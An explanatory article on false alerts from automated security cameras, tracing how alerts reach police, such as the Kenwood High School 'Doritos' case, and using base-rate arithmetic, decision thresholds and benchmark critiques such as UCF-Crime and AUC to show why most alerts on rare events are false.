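# False alerts from automated security cameras, and how operators and police respond to them

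## How a camera alert reaches a police officer, and what counts as false

Automated security cameras are ordinary surveillance cameras connected to software that analyses the video as it arrives and alerts a person when it detects a specified object or event, such as a gun, a fight, an unattended bag or someone in a closed area. France's data protection authority, CNIL (2024), calls them "augmented" cameras. Demand for them comes largely from a shortage of people to watch the video. SNCF, the French national railway, has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them, according to the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation of a French trial of such software around the 2024 Olympic Games.

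An alert is false if the software reports an event that did not occur. A false alert may take up ten seconds of a control-room operator's time, or it may end with armed police searching teenagers outside a school. The outcome depends on who handles the alert between the camera and the officers on the street, and on how much each of them can see.

### From the camera to the officer

In the French trial, cameras sent their video to servers, where software analysed each stream. Staff had already drawn a detection zone on each camera's picture and set the thresholds, such as the number of people per square metre that counted as a dangerous crowd. A detector computes a number from the picture (a score for how closely a shape resembles a gun, say, or a count of heads), and the system sends an alert only if that number reaches the threshold. At SNCF, an alert consisted of a camera, a date, a time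 and a type of event. The system immediately deleted the working images, in which the software had outlined people and objects, and the operator could not tell how far above the threshold the number had been.

The operator then opened the ordinary camera picture, with nothing marked on it, and looked for the cause, using neighbouring cameras where useful. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, would have liked the software to mark the spot, but SNCF, the other big transport operator, preferred its staff to analyse the image without any influence from the software. In *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?*, Mumcu, Jones and colleagues (2026) also favour marking the spot, because an operator facing a busy scene may not see what the alert is about. Of 46 papers on detecting unusual events in video at five leading conferences in 2024 and 2025, only five tested whether a method finds the right place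 in the picture.

Verification means that a person checks an alert before anyone goes to the scene. At RATP, operators in a separate room did this, working in pairs when in doubt. They contacted the security command post only if an alert looked real, naming the camera and the type of event, and the command post decided whether to send a team. RATP chose this arrangement because it lacked space for more screens.

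Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, describes a longer chain for Omnilert, a gun-detection product used in American schools. The software estimates the likelihood of a threat, the company's monitoring staff review anything that passes the threshold, and school security staff then decide whether to involve the police. These notifications can include much more than the French ones: video, an enlarged image of the suspected weapon, and the alert's current status. Baltimore County Public Schools, in its *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), says that its own safety staff do the review instead, and that other administrators receive the alerts and cancellations for awareness only.

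That statement also includes a timeline of one alert, at Kenwood High School in Maryland on 20 October 2025. The software raised the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06 three people, including one from the county police department, had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer who works with the school, who called the local precinct because school hours were over. The first officer arrived at 7:23, in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". Four students who later sued say the object was a bag of Doritos.

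Almost everything that would have helped the arriving officer judge the report was lost as the alert was passed along. The software produced a score, and the reviewers, who could look at the picture, overruled it. The principal passed on the alert, and the precinct ended up with a phrase about a person, although the district stresses that the software flags objects and never individuals. Nobody could tell from that phrase that the report was based only on a camera image, or that three people had already dismissed the alert.

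The score would not have helped much by itself. Direct Message News' *AI mistook a Doritos bag for a gun* (2026) reports that it was 90%. A detector's score measures how strongly an image matches patterns the software learned from its training pictures. A score of 90% can be read as a 90% chance of a real gun only if someone has checked, on comparable cameras, that nine in ten alerts with that score turn out to be guns.

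### What the detectors measure

Every detector responds to a visible feature that often accompanies danger, so harmless things that share the feature also set it off. The earliest systems used brightness. *Künstliche Intelligenz (KI) in der Videosicherheitstechnik* (2025), from the German security-industry association BHE, describes 1970s software that compared the pixels in one window of the picture from moment to moment, so rain, snow and bushes moving in the wind all raised alarms. Current products recognise people, vehicles and animals, typically after training on at least hundreds of thousands of labelled images, and BHE says they ignore moving branches. At the Olympic site of Vaires-sur-Marne, however, the French evaluators noted many false alerts from branches, animals and insects that the software had mistaken for intruders.

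Under **zone and direction rules**, the software raises an alert when a person's outline falls inside a zone that staff have drawn, such as a railway track, or when someone moves against the permitted direction. Because the image is flat, the head and shoulders of a passenger standing safely on a platform may overlap the track from the camera's angle, and the software then reports a person on the line.

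**Object detectors** identify objects by their shape. When the city of Cannes tried gun detection at its 2024 film festival, outstretched arms and a person scratching their nose set off alerts, while the software missed some guns that police officers were carrying close to the body. A detector for abandoned bags also measures time, and sends an alert when nobody has been beside a bag-like object for a set period, one minute in an example from the Comité d'évaluation. The French software could not tell one person from another, so a stranger pausing next to a forgotten suitcase could prevent the alert.

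**Pose and action recognition** software uses the position and movement of the body to assign a label such as "fall" or "fight". It treats a shape lying on the ground as a sign of an injured person. The Paris police gave up on fall detection during set-up because the software confused people with any object of similar size in the street.

**Anomaly detectors** flag unusual events. Developers train them on normal footage, ideally from the same camera, and the software then scores how far each new scene departs from it. Mumcu and colleagues defend training on a single camera because what is normal depends on the place. A fight is routine inside a boxing ring but not in the audience, and loitering may be ordinary on one corner and odd on the next. Most recent research has moved to general models that apply one standard of normality to every scene, and these tend to flag the boxers too. The single-camera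 method also has a drawback, since most unusual events are harmless.

**Vision-language models**, which take in images and produce text, are the newest addition. *Cog-VADU* (2026) presents one such method, which uses a pretrained model with no further training. The paper describes context as what older detectors lacked, since they computed their scores from appearance and motion. In *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*, Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version with two steps. One model writes a short description of a clip, and a second model scores how strongly that description implies each label on a list. The system then picks the label with the highest score. Users can add a label to the list to detect a new kind of event. The description serves as the proxy for danger, and the second model cannot recover anything the first left out of it.

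Descriptions of all these products often include the word "suspicious". CNCDH's *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024), an opinion by France's human rights commission, refers to software that detects predetermined suspicious events, and BHE lists left luggage and unusual movement patterns as suspicious behaviour. The French evaluators wrote that the products in the Olympic trial performed no behavioural analysis and only reported situations, such as a person on the ground. Their wording is better, because suspicion is a judgement about what somebody intends, and intentions aren't visible in an image. BHE gives the example of a person running through the picture, who may be fleeing from danger or trying to catch a bus. A vision-language model can improve the guess by taking account of the bus, as a human guard would, but both are still inferring a purpose from circumstances.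 An alert headed "suspicious behaviour" gives the operator that inference even though the software has established only that someone crossed a line or stood still for too long.

### Four outcomes and five measures

For an abandoned bag, the possible outcomes are these:

| | The software raises an alert | The software raises no alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone has abandoned a bag** | True positive | False negative (a missed event) |
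| **Nobody has abandoned a bag** | False positive (a false alert) | True negative |

The usual measures of quality divide these outcomes by different totals. Suppose a station has 1,000 one-minute clips, ten of which show an abandoned bag. A detector raises an alert on all ten and on ten harmless clips.

| Measure | In this example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of real events that trigger an alert | 10 of 10 | 100% |
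| False-positive rate: share of harmless cases that trigger an alert | 10 of 990 | about 1% |
| Precision: share of alerts that are correct | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Accuracy: share of all cases that the detector classifies correctly | 990 of 1,000 | 99% |
| False alerts per camera-hour | 10 in 16.7 hours | 0.6 |

A vendor could truthfully call this imaginary detector 99% accurate even though half of its alerts are false. A detector that never raised an alert would also be 99% accurate on the same clips. By Bayes' rule, precision depends heavily on how rare the event is, so a precision figure from one site may not apply at another. The last row probably matters most to the person in the control room. SNCF and RATP each analysed up to 300 video streams at once, and on that many streams this detector would produce 180 false alerts an hour, or three a minute.

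"99% accurate" can mean that 99% of all cases are classified correctly, that sensitivity is 99%, that precision is 99%, or that the false-positive rate is 1%. BHE gives buyers a table of what such claims imply, which equates 99% with 1,000 errors in 100,000 detections. But BHE counts both false alarms and missed events as errors, and a missed event is not a detection, so the table's denominator is unclear. BHE notes that no test standard yet defines an "intelligent" camera, and it advises buyers to ask how and under what conditions a manufacturer arrived at its figure.

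In real tests too, the more accurate model can raise more false alerts. On a public collection of clips that show either fighting or normal activity, Benschop and colleagues found that the small model Gemma-3 was 86% accurate with a false-positive rate of 20.5%, while VideoLLaMA-3 was 83% accurate with a false-positive rate of 8.5%. A buyer who went by accuracy alone would choose Gemma-3, which raised more than twice as many false alerts on normal clips.

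A working control room can rarely calculate all five measures. Somebody would have to watch all the video to count the missed events and true negatives, and the Comité d'évaluation reports that the French operators seldom did so even for a sample. Calculating precision requires only a log of alerts and their outcomes. Published figures therefore need careful reading. When SNCF reported 62% "false positives" for abandoned objects, it meant that 168 of 270 alerts were false, which is a precision of 38%. The share of harmless scenes that triggered an alert can't be calculated from those figures.

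Settings also change the totals. RATP's supplier set a minimum of 30 seconds between alerts of the same kind from the same zone. Depending on that interval, one cleaner's bucket could count as a single false alert or as dozens. For crowd movements, RATP set the speed threshold so high that the software raised no alerts during the Games, so the absence of false alerts doesn't show that the detector works.

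### Correct alerts that nobody needs

The table of four outcomes works only if people agree on what counts as the event, and often they do not. The Comité d'évaluation separates "technical" false positives, in which the software makes a mistake, from "operational" ones, in which it does what its settings require but the result is of no use. Detecting a reflection as a person on the track is a technical false positive. An alert about an authorised maintenance worker on the track is an operational one, because the software has correctly detected a person in a closed zone but the operator has nothing to do. An alert is operationally relevant only if the event occurred and staff need to act on it.

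In practice, it is hard to decide which alerts are false. The committee was willing to count the detection of a suitcase as a success even if its owner was standing just outside the picture, since a suitcase that appears to be alone is reasonable for a human to check. Under SNCF's own rule for objects, a bucket or a broom was irrelevant because anyone can see what it holds, but a closed bag, an opaque bin liner or a gas cylinder might deserve a check. At a later test in Cannes, the software detected a toy gun that someone had won at a fairground stall, and the evaluators listed this among the signs of improvement. It was an improvement for a product that detects gun-shaped objects, but a police officer on the way to the scene would have called it a false alarm.

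Two operators can publish very different precision figures for the same software and the same week of video, depending on whether they count alerts triggered by cleaners and toy guns as false. Retraining the detector to recognise tracks or people better will reduce technical errors, but maintenance workers will keep triggering alerts until someone changes the monitored zone, the monitoring hours or the alert rule.

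Operators may trust alerts too much or too little. Automation bias, which psychologists have studied in controlled experiments, is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of checking the other information available. In a control room, it would mean passing on a gun alert without studying the picture. The cry-wolf effect is a slower or weaker response to alerts after many false ones. The Comité d'évaluation warned of this danger when it said that too many false positives make operators lose trust in the software.

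## Why most alerts are false when the event is rare

An operator who opens an alert wants to know how likely it is to be real, which is the detector's precision. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate describe how often a detector reacts to a known object, such as a gun or a harmless umbrella, but the operator doesn't yet know what caused the alert. Bayes' rule gives the precision from these two rates and the base rate. When the base rate is very low, it affects the result more than almost anything else.

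### From error rates to precision

Suppose 100,000 people pass through a station in a day and 10 of them take part in a real incident. The software examines each person once, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which is far lower than the false-positive rates Benschop and colleagues measured.

Nine of the ten people trigger an alert. So do 1% of the other 99,990, or about 1,000 people. The operator therefore receives about 1,009 alerts, of which nine are correct, and the precision is 0.9%. In general:

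precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all passers-by who trigger a correct alert, and the denominator is the share who trigger any alert.

Working in odds is often quicker. Before any alert, the odds that a given passer-by is part of an incident are 1 to 9,999. The system flags 90% of people in an incident and 1% of everyone else, so an alert is 90 times as likely for someone in an incident. Multiplying the starting odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio, gives 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111. The alert makes an incident about 90 times as likely as before, but it is still almost certainly false.

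For half of the alerts to be true, the 99,990 harmless people could trigger only nine alerts in total, a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or one in 11,000. Better sensitivity would hardly help, because catching all ten people would raise the precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. The table gives the precision for other combinations, all at a sensitivity of 90%.

| Base rate | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 0.1% | False-positive rate 0.01% |
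|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8% |

Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold raises precision about as much as increasing the base rate tenfold. Manufacturers can try to lower the false-positive rate, but the base rate depends on where the buyer puts the cameras and what the buyer sets them to detect.

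The same arithmetic holds for any detector of rare events. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied it to software that searches a computer network's activity logs for signs of a break-in. In the example, a small site produces a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each affecting about ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even with perfect sensitivity, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the software would still handle 99.9% of harmless records correctly, but only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson compared this requirement with published test results and found that several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, though the best of those that look for known attack patterns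 came close.

Collision-warning systems in cars have the same problem. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, concluded that because collisions are so rare, only a small proportion of warnings would be true even if the device was sensitive and had a low false-positive rate.

Sensitivity is easy to mistake for precision. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* reports that Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, noticed fellow psychologists making this mistake. Many of the surgeons in *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* neglected base rates to some degree.

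An operator can trust the absence of an alert far more than an alert, but assuming that every passer-by is harmless would be almost as accurate. In the station example, about 99,000 people trigger no alert and one of them is in an incident, so the absence of an alert is correct 99.999% of the time. Assuming that everyone is harmless would be correct 99.99% of the time.

### Counting by the hour

The station example assumes that the software judges each person once. Real video is continuous, and how many chances the software has to make an error depends on whether it judges every frame, every clip or every person it tracks. A false-positive rate therefore means little unless the vendor also states the unit. Axelsson had the same problem with log records, and used blocks of ten as the unit while admitting that a more detailed study would use different units for different detectors and attacks.

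Measuring false alerts per camera-hour avoids the problem. A detector that raises one false alert per 100 camera-hours will raise about one every four days on a single camera. A network of 1,000 cameras records 24,000 camera-hours a day, so it produces 240 false alerts a day, or ten an hour. If the software checks the video in one-minute clips, that is a false-positive rate of less than 0.02%.

If the network sees one real incident a day and the software detects it, one alert in 241 is correct, a precision of 0.4%. For precision to reach 50%, each camera could raise only one false alert every 1,000 days, or nearly three years.

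Adding cameras tends to raise the share of alerts that are false. A city usually has reason to put its first cameras where it expects trouble, and later ones on quieter streets add harmless video faster than they add incidents. Axelsson expected the same problem with computers, because faster machines would produce more log data and attacks were unlikely to increase as quickly.

### Why a score of 0.9 is not a 90% chance

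A detector's score is a probability only if it is calibrated, so that, for example, nine in ten cases scored 0.9 are real. A score that is calibrated on one collection of video can be badly miscalibrated on another, because calibration depends on the mix of real and harmless cases.

Suppose a developer tests a gun detector on 1,000 clips that show a gun and 1,000 that do not. The detector gives 100 clips a score of 0.9, and 90 of them show a gun, so that score is perfectly calibrated on these clips. It is also nine times as common among clips with a gun (90 in 1,000) as among clips without one (10 in 1,000).

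On a camera network where one clip in 10,000 shows a gun, 1,000 gun clips come with about ten million harmless ones. The gun clips again yield 90 scores of 0.9, and the harmless clips, at the same rate of 10 in 1,000, yield about 100,000. Only about one in 1,100 clips with that score therefore shows a gun. The score multiplies the odds of a gun by nine in both cases, but this raises them from 1:1 to 9:1 in the balanced collection and from 1:9,999 to 9:9,999 on the network. A score calibrated on the balanced collection would have to be about 0.99999 to mean a 90% chance of a gun on the network. The 90% score in the Kenwood case could overstate the chance of a gun just as badly.

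Given an estimate of the base rate, the software can make this correction before it shows the score. The correction doesn't change the order of the alerts, so even uncorrected scores can help an operator choose which alert to open first. It does assume that harmless clips on the network resemble those in the developer's collection. If the collection contained few umbrellas and snack packets, a score of 0.9 will be more common among harmless scenes on the network than it was in the developer's test, and the chance that the alert is real will be lower than the corrected score.

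### A person as the second test

Verification is a second test of the detector's alerts, so Bayes' rule applies again, with the detector's precision as the new base rate. Suppose the reviewer in the station example passes on 95% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones. A guard or the police then receive about 8.6 true alerts a day, and the number of false ones falls from 1,000 to 50. Precision rises from 0.9% to about 15%, but the reviewer wrongly dismisses a true alert about every second day.

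That calculation depends on how the reviewer performs on the software's own false alerts. These are the harmless scenes that looked most like incidents to the detector, and many will look like incidents to a person too, such as a dark, blurred object held at arm's length. If the reviewer forwards 40% of the false alerts instead of 5%, 400 remain and precision reaches only about 2%. Testing that reviewer on ordinary footage might not reveal the weakness.

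Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), writing about diagnosis in medicine and other fields in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, say that new evidence should count only to the extent that it is independent of what the diagnostician already has, because counting the same information twice distorts the estimate. A second reviewer with the same skill would raise the precision from 15% to about 76% if the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated. But two people looking at the same blurred picture tend to make the same mistake, so the second opinion may add almost nothing. A view from another camera, the thirty seconds of video before the alert, or a call to somebody on the spot is worth more, because each can reveal something missing from the original image.

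### When it makes sense to act on a doubtful alert

Low precision can make a detector seem useless. Meehl and Rosen held that a psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. The station detector fails that standard because it makes about 1,001 errors a day, while a guard who ignored it and assumed that nothing ever happens would make ten. *Predictive validities* (2009) makes a similar point about admissions tests: when nearly all applicants are suitable, any fallible test misclassifies more of them than treating everybody as suitable would.

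But these comparisons give every error the same weight. Spending ten seconds on a picture of a broom matters far less than missing a stabbing, so an operator can be right to open an alert they know is almost certainly false. Checking all 1,009 alerts at ten seconds each takes 2.8 hours of one operator's day, or about 19 minutes for each true alert found. Many employers would consider that worthwhile for serious incidents.

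Under decision theory, an alert warrants a response if the precision multiplied by the harm a response would prevent exceeds the chance of a false alert multiplied by the cost of responding to one. Suppose a response to a real incident prevents harm worth 10,000 units. The costs below are invented, but they show how much the decision depends on the response.

| Response | Cost if the alert is false | Lowest precision that justifies it |
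|---|---|---|
| An operator looks at the picture | 1 | 0.01% |
| An unarmed guard walks over | 500 | about 5% |
| Armed police stop the person | 5,000 | about 33% |

An unreviewed alert has a 0.9% chance of being correct, which justifies only a look. An alert that passes careful review has a 15% chance, which also justifies sending the guard. If the same images fool both the reviewer and the software, the chance is only 2%, too low to send the guard. None of these figures justifies an armed stop. Most of the harm from such a stop falls on the person the software flagged, who may be frightened, humiliated or injured, so a camera operator that counts only its own wages and fuel will accept too little evidence for one.

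Doctors already use such graded responses. Swets and colleagues write that doctors may consider a 5% probability of breast cancer enough to justify further steps, such as more imaging, an earlier re-examination or a biopsy. They also suggest setting two or three thresholds when the available actions differ in severity.

Lowering a threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false alerts. In one illustration, lowering the cancer threshold from 5% to 2% raises the sensitivity from 80% to 95% and the false-positive rate from 20% to 50%. With the same changes in both rates, the station would each day catch one or two more of the ten people and get about 30,000 more false alerts.

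Swets and colleagues give a formula for the best setting, which comes from the theory of radar and other electronic signals. As staff lower the threshold, each extra percentage point of false positives buys a certain amount of extra sensitivity, and the purchase becomes steadily worse. They should stop when that amount has fallen to:

(probability of no event ÷ probability of an event) × (benefit of a correct silence + cost of a false alert) ÷ (benefit of a correct alert + cost of a miss)

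At the station, harmless cases outnumber real incidents by 9,999 to 1. If the stakes were the same in both cases, the threshold would have to be so strict that the software would hardly ever raise an alert. If the stakes in a real incident are 1,000 times those in a harmless case, the threshold falls from 9,999 to about 10, and the operator should accept up to 1,000 additional false alerts to catch one more person in an incident. A supplier that sets the same factory threshold for every customer is therefore guessing each customer's base rate and stakes.

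Caution is hardest to defend when an attack could have many victims. If the harm is 1,000,000 units instead of 10,000, an armed stop becomes worthwhile at a precision of 0.5%, and even unreviewed alerts are precise enough. This argument is valid, but it compares an armed stop only with doing nothing, and a reviewer could check the alert first. Sending armed police to every alert would cause 1,000 false stops a day, for a total harm of 5,000,000 units. With a careful review, 50 false stops cause 250,000 units of harm, and the true alerts that the reviewer wrongly dismisses add about 450,000. Even the reviewer who forwards 40% of the false alerts does better than no review. Skipping the check would be better only if a missed attack did more than about 2,000 times as much harm as a false armed stop, or if the minute or so that the check takes would itself lead to deaths. The harm counted for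 a false armed stop should also include the risk that someone is killed.

The rule favours the detector because it counts all the harm that the response prevents as a benefit of the true alert, although a witness might have phoned the police at the same moment. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) argues that sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients with a negative result) do not inform clinical decisions, and that clinical research should value tests by decision theory. On that view, the value of an alert is how much it improves on what staff would have done without it.

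The rule also assumes that each false alert does the same amount of harm, however many came before it. But an operator may check the thousandth alert of the day less carefully than the first. Axelsson thought that if precision was low, a security officer would soon learn to ignore every alarm, even with time to investigate them all. He had no experiments from computer security to support this and relied on studies of power stations and similar plants. Acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring them makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explores a compromise that it calls waiting-time policies.

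### Where the simple model breaks down

All these calculations use one base rate and fixed error rates, and treat each passer-by as a separate case. Real sites differ in ways that can raise or lower precision.

Cameras are often in places where trouble is common. If one person in 100 at a site is involved in an incident, 48% of the same detector's alerts are correct. A zone that is empty at night also produces few false alerts, because hardly anybody is there to trigger them. But a busy nightlife street with many fights also has many people dancing, hugging and chasing each other, so the false-positive rate may rise along with the base rate. The relevant base rate is that of the specific event, on that camera, at that time of day. For example, a street with frequent thefts can still have almost nobody carrying a gun.

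Usually nobody knows the base rate exactly. Meehl and Rosen complained that reports on psychological tests "virtually never" included base rates, and Axelsson called the probabilities in the intrusion example subjective. But the conclusion that most alerts are false holds even if the estimated base rate is far off. In the station example, real incidents would have to be about 100 times more common than assumed before half of the alerts were true.

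Alerts also come in clusters. A reflection that causes a false alert at noon may cause another every few seconds until the sun moves. If the 1,000 false alerts at the station come from only 50 scenes, and each of the nine true alerts comes from a different incident, the precision is 0.9% by alert but 15% by scene. An operator who recognises the reflection can dismiss the repeats quickly. True alerts can cluster too, since the nine people who trigger them may all be in one fight, which would lower the precision by scene. Repeated alerts about the same object, such as a suitcase, add little evidence to the first.

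False alerts can also fall repeatedly on the same people. If errors were random, a commuter who passed the station's cameras once a day would trigger three or four false alerts a year. If the software reacts to a lasting trait, such as using a walking stick or moving in a certain way, most commuters will trigger none and a few will trigger one nearly every day. An average false-positive rate does not show this difference, which matters a good deal for how false alerts affect the people flagged.

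Error rates change with weather, light and crowds. Suppose a detector has a false-positive rate of 0.1% on dry days and 5% in heavy rain, at a station where it rains heavily one day in ten. On a dry day it raises about 100 false alerts and its precision is 8%. On a wet day it raises 5,000 false alerts and its precision is 0.2%. Over ten days, the single wet day accounts for about 85% of false alerts, and the overall precision is 1.5%. A trial run in a dry week would overstate the overall precision more than fivefold.

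Swets and colleagues warn that a statistical rule loses accuracy when people apply it to cases substantially different from those used to build it. For false alerts, the harmless cases matter most. Axelsson discussed a large American test in which the organisers exposed intrusion detectors to new kinds of attack. The detectors' sensitivity fell sharply, but their false-positive rate did not rise. Axelsson suspected that this was because the organisers had varied the attacks but left the ordinary network traffic much as it had been in training. An equivalent camera test would show new fights and new weapons against the same clean background used in training.

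## What laboratory benchmarks show about accuracy

Researchers usually test a detector on a benchmark, a public collection of videos in which people have marked the events of interest. Everyone uses the same videos, so the scores allow a fair comparison between methods. They are much less informative about false alerts, because a benchmark contains a few hours of harmless video, while a single camera records 24 hours of it on most days.

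### UCF-Crime

The best-known benchmark for crime and violence is UCF-Crime, which Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018) describe in *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*. They searched YouTube and LiveLeak in several languages for phrases such as "road accident" and kept 1,900 surveillance videos totalling 128 hours. Half show one of 13 kinds of event, including fighting, burglary, shooting and shoplifting, and half show ordinary activity. The team discarded pranks, edited clips and any video in which the event was unclear, so the benchmark lacks many of the scenes that an operator would find hardest to judge.

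Sultani and colleagues labelled each of the 1,610 training videos only by whether it contained an event, because marking the start and end of every event would have taken too long. Their software cut every video into 32 segments and scored each one. During training, it took the highest-scoring segments of one video with an event and one normal video, and adjusted the model to widen the gap between their scores. The top segment of a normal video is the harmless moment that the model scores as most like a crime, so lowering its score trains the model directly against false alerts.

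The remaining 290 videos form the test set, and 140 of them (48%) show a crime or an accident. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flagged 1.9% of the footage in normal videos, while an older method that learned only from normal footage flagged 27.2%. In one night video, the model missed a burglar entering an office through a window and raised false alarms over insects flying past the lens. In another video, it flagged people gathering to watch a relay race.

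People also disagree about which of the benchmark's videos show an event. For *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), annotators recategorised every video in the training and test sets that the original team had labelled abnormal. They judged at least 30% of the videos in the stealing, shoplifting and burglary categories to be normal. A person carrying a T-shirt out of a shop may be a thief or a member of staff, and the video often doesn't show which. In these categories, some of the errors counted against a detector therefore reflect disagreement about the label.

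### What the area under the curve measures

The usual score on UCF-Crime is the area under the curve (AUC) that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen frame from an event scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless frame. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

AUC is convenient for comparing methods because it needs no threshold and does not change when events become rarer. But how many of an operator's alerts are false depends on the threshold and the base rate. For example, a detector that flags every event and 10% of harmless video has an AUC of 95%, and so does one that flags 90% of events and no harmless video, if both can only answer yes or no. On a camera where nothing happens, the first detector flags 2.4 hours of video a day and the second flags none.

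Scores have risen a lot since Sultani and colleagues reached an AUC of 75.4% in 2018. *VIDE* (Nguetche, Belal and colleagues, 2026) lists a best result of 91.6%, from a 2025 detector called GS-MoE. The paper's own method, also called VIDE, reaches 90.3% using pretrained models with no further training. *Decoupled Sensitivity-Consistency Learning for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports 89.4% for a detector trained on the benchmark. VIDE scores higher on two other collections, reaching 95.9% on XD-Violence, which contains 4,754 videos from films and the web, and 95.3% on MSAD, a newer set with sharper pictures and more kinds of event.

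Average precision (AP) is closer to what an operator needs. It averages precision over a range of thresholds as the detector catches more of the event footage, and it falls when events are rare. VIDE's AP on UCF-Crime is only 43.3%. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of 80.6% for AR-Net, an older detector, but 20.7% for the area under its precision-recall curve, a measure closely related to AP.

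VIDE's AP is 86.8% on XD-Violence, twice its figure on UCF-Crime. The base rate probably explains part of that difference. Among videos that contain an event, the event takes up a median of 14% of the running time in UCF-Crime, 35% in XD-Violence and 58% in MSAD, according to Nguetche and colleagues. Events would take up a far smaller share of the footage from a camera in a station or a school corridor than in any of these datasets, so the same detector would have a lower AP there.

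### From a benchmark score to a day of alerts

A few papers also report how much normal footage their model flags, which allows a rough estimate of how much video a camera would wrongly flag in a day. *Adaptive Multi-Granularity Temporal Modeling for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (Li and Xiao, 2026) describes a detector that reaches an AUC of 87.2% on UCF-Crime and flags 0.54% of the frames in normal test videos. At that rate, a camera that sees only harmless activity would flag nearly eight of the day's 1,440 minutes. The table gives the same estimate for earlier detectors on the same benchmark.

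| Detector | Share of normal footage flagged | Flagged video per camera per day |
|---|---|---|
| Sultani and colleagues, 2018 | 1.9% | 27 minutes |
| UR-DMU, 2023 | 1.05% | 15 minutes |
| Li and Xiao, 2026 | 0.54% | 8 minutes |

If these thresholds are comparable, the amount of falsely flagged video has fallen by more than two thirds in eight years. (Another table in Li and Xiao's paper gives 0.34% for what appears to be the same model, which would mean five minutes a day.)

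The number of alerts depends on how the flagged frames are spread over the day. If they come in stretches of ten seconds, eight minutes of flagged frames would produce about 47 alerts per camera. Across the 300 video streams that SNCF analysed at once, that would be about 14,000 false alerts a day, or nearly ten a minute. A minimum interval between alerts, like the one RATP's supplier set, would merge some of them.

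Precision is harder to estimate because Li and Xiao's tables do not give the model's sensitivity at the same threshold. Suppose a camera records a one-minute incident each month, and the detector flags all of it. The detector would also flag about 233 minutes of harmless video that month, so less than half a percent of the flagged video would show the incident.

When a vendor claims "99% accurate", the figure could also be an AUC. This is a fifth possible meaning, and buyers can learn less about false alerts from it than from the other four. Vendors would help buyers more by stating the sensitivity and the number of false alerts per camera-hour at the threshold they intend to use, measured on cameras like the buyer's.

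### The same camera and the next one

The AUC on UCF-Crime mostly compares frames from different videos, for example a robbery in a dim shop and a quiet car park at noon. A detector can get many of these comparisons right by recognising the kind of place or recording. On a real camera, it has to distinguish a robbery from other footage of the same shop.

Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2026), in *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, took the scores that existing detectors had given to the test videos and recalculated the AUC, comparing event frames only with harmless frames from the same video. Some of their results were:

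| Detector | Usual AUC | AUC within the same video |
|---|---|---|
| GS-MoE | 91.6% | 86.8% |
| π-VAD | 90.3% | 79.7% |
| DSANet | 89.4% | 69.8% |
| VadCLIP | 87.8% | 67.6% |
| UR-DMU | 87.0% | 74.1% |

GS-MoE's score drops little, but DSANet and VadCLIP lose about 20 points each. Part of the loss may come from the labels, since annotators often disagree about when an event ends, and these disagreements affect comparisons within a video most. When Abdulaziz and Bondarev used labels from several annotators, VadCLIP's score within the same video rose to 74.8%, still well below the 89.5% it scored on the usual comparison with the same labels.

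Nguetche and colleagues found much the same with PRISM, the method they built VIDE on. They gave every clip in a video that video's average score, which removes all information about when the event happened. The AUC was still between 83% and 92% across three benchmarks. When they compared clips only by how far their scores were above or below their own video's average, the AUC was between 58% and 72%.

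Abdulaziz and Bondarev also found that every detector they examined scored uneventful footage systematically differently depending on its resolution and colour encoding. Most also reacted to the type of location and the density of the crowd. These differences rarely inflated the benchmark results, because they shifted the scores of event frames and harmless frames alike. They could cause more trouble in a control room that applies one threshold to every camera. A camera whose picture raises all scores would produce false alerts continually, and one whose picture lowers them would miss events.

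Liu and colleagues gave the most extreme demonstration by rearranging ShanghaiTech, a collection filmed at 13 places on a campus, so that some places appeared in training only in normal videos and others only in abnormal ones. In new places, the detector had an AUC of 94.6% and flagged 0.38% of normal footage. They then tested it on the training places with the roles swapped, showing normal activity where it had seen only abnormal events and the reverse. The AUC fell to 16.4%, far worse than guessing, and the detector flagged 44.1% of normal footage, because it had learned to associate certain places with abnormal events. No sensible buyer would deliberately train a detector on such an unbalanced collection, but web collections such as UCF-Crime have a milder form of the same flaw, since they rarely include normal footage of the places where the crimes happened.

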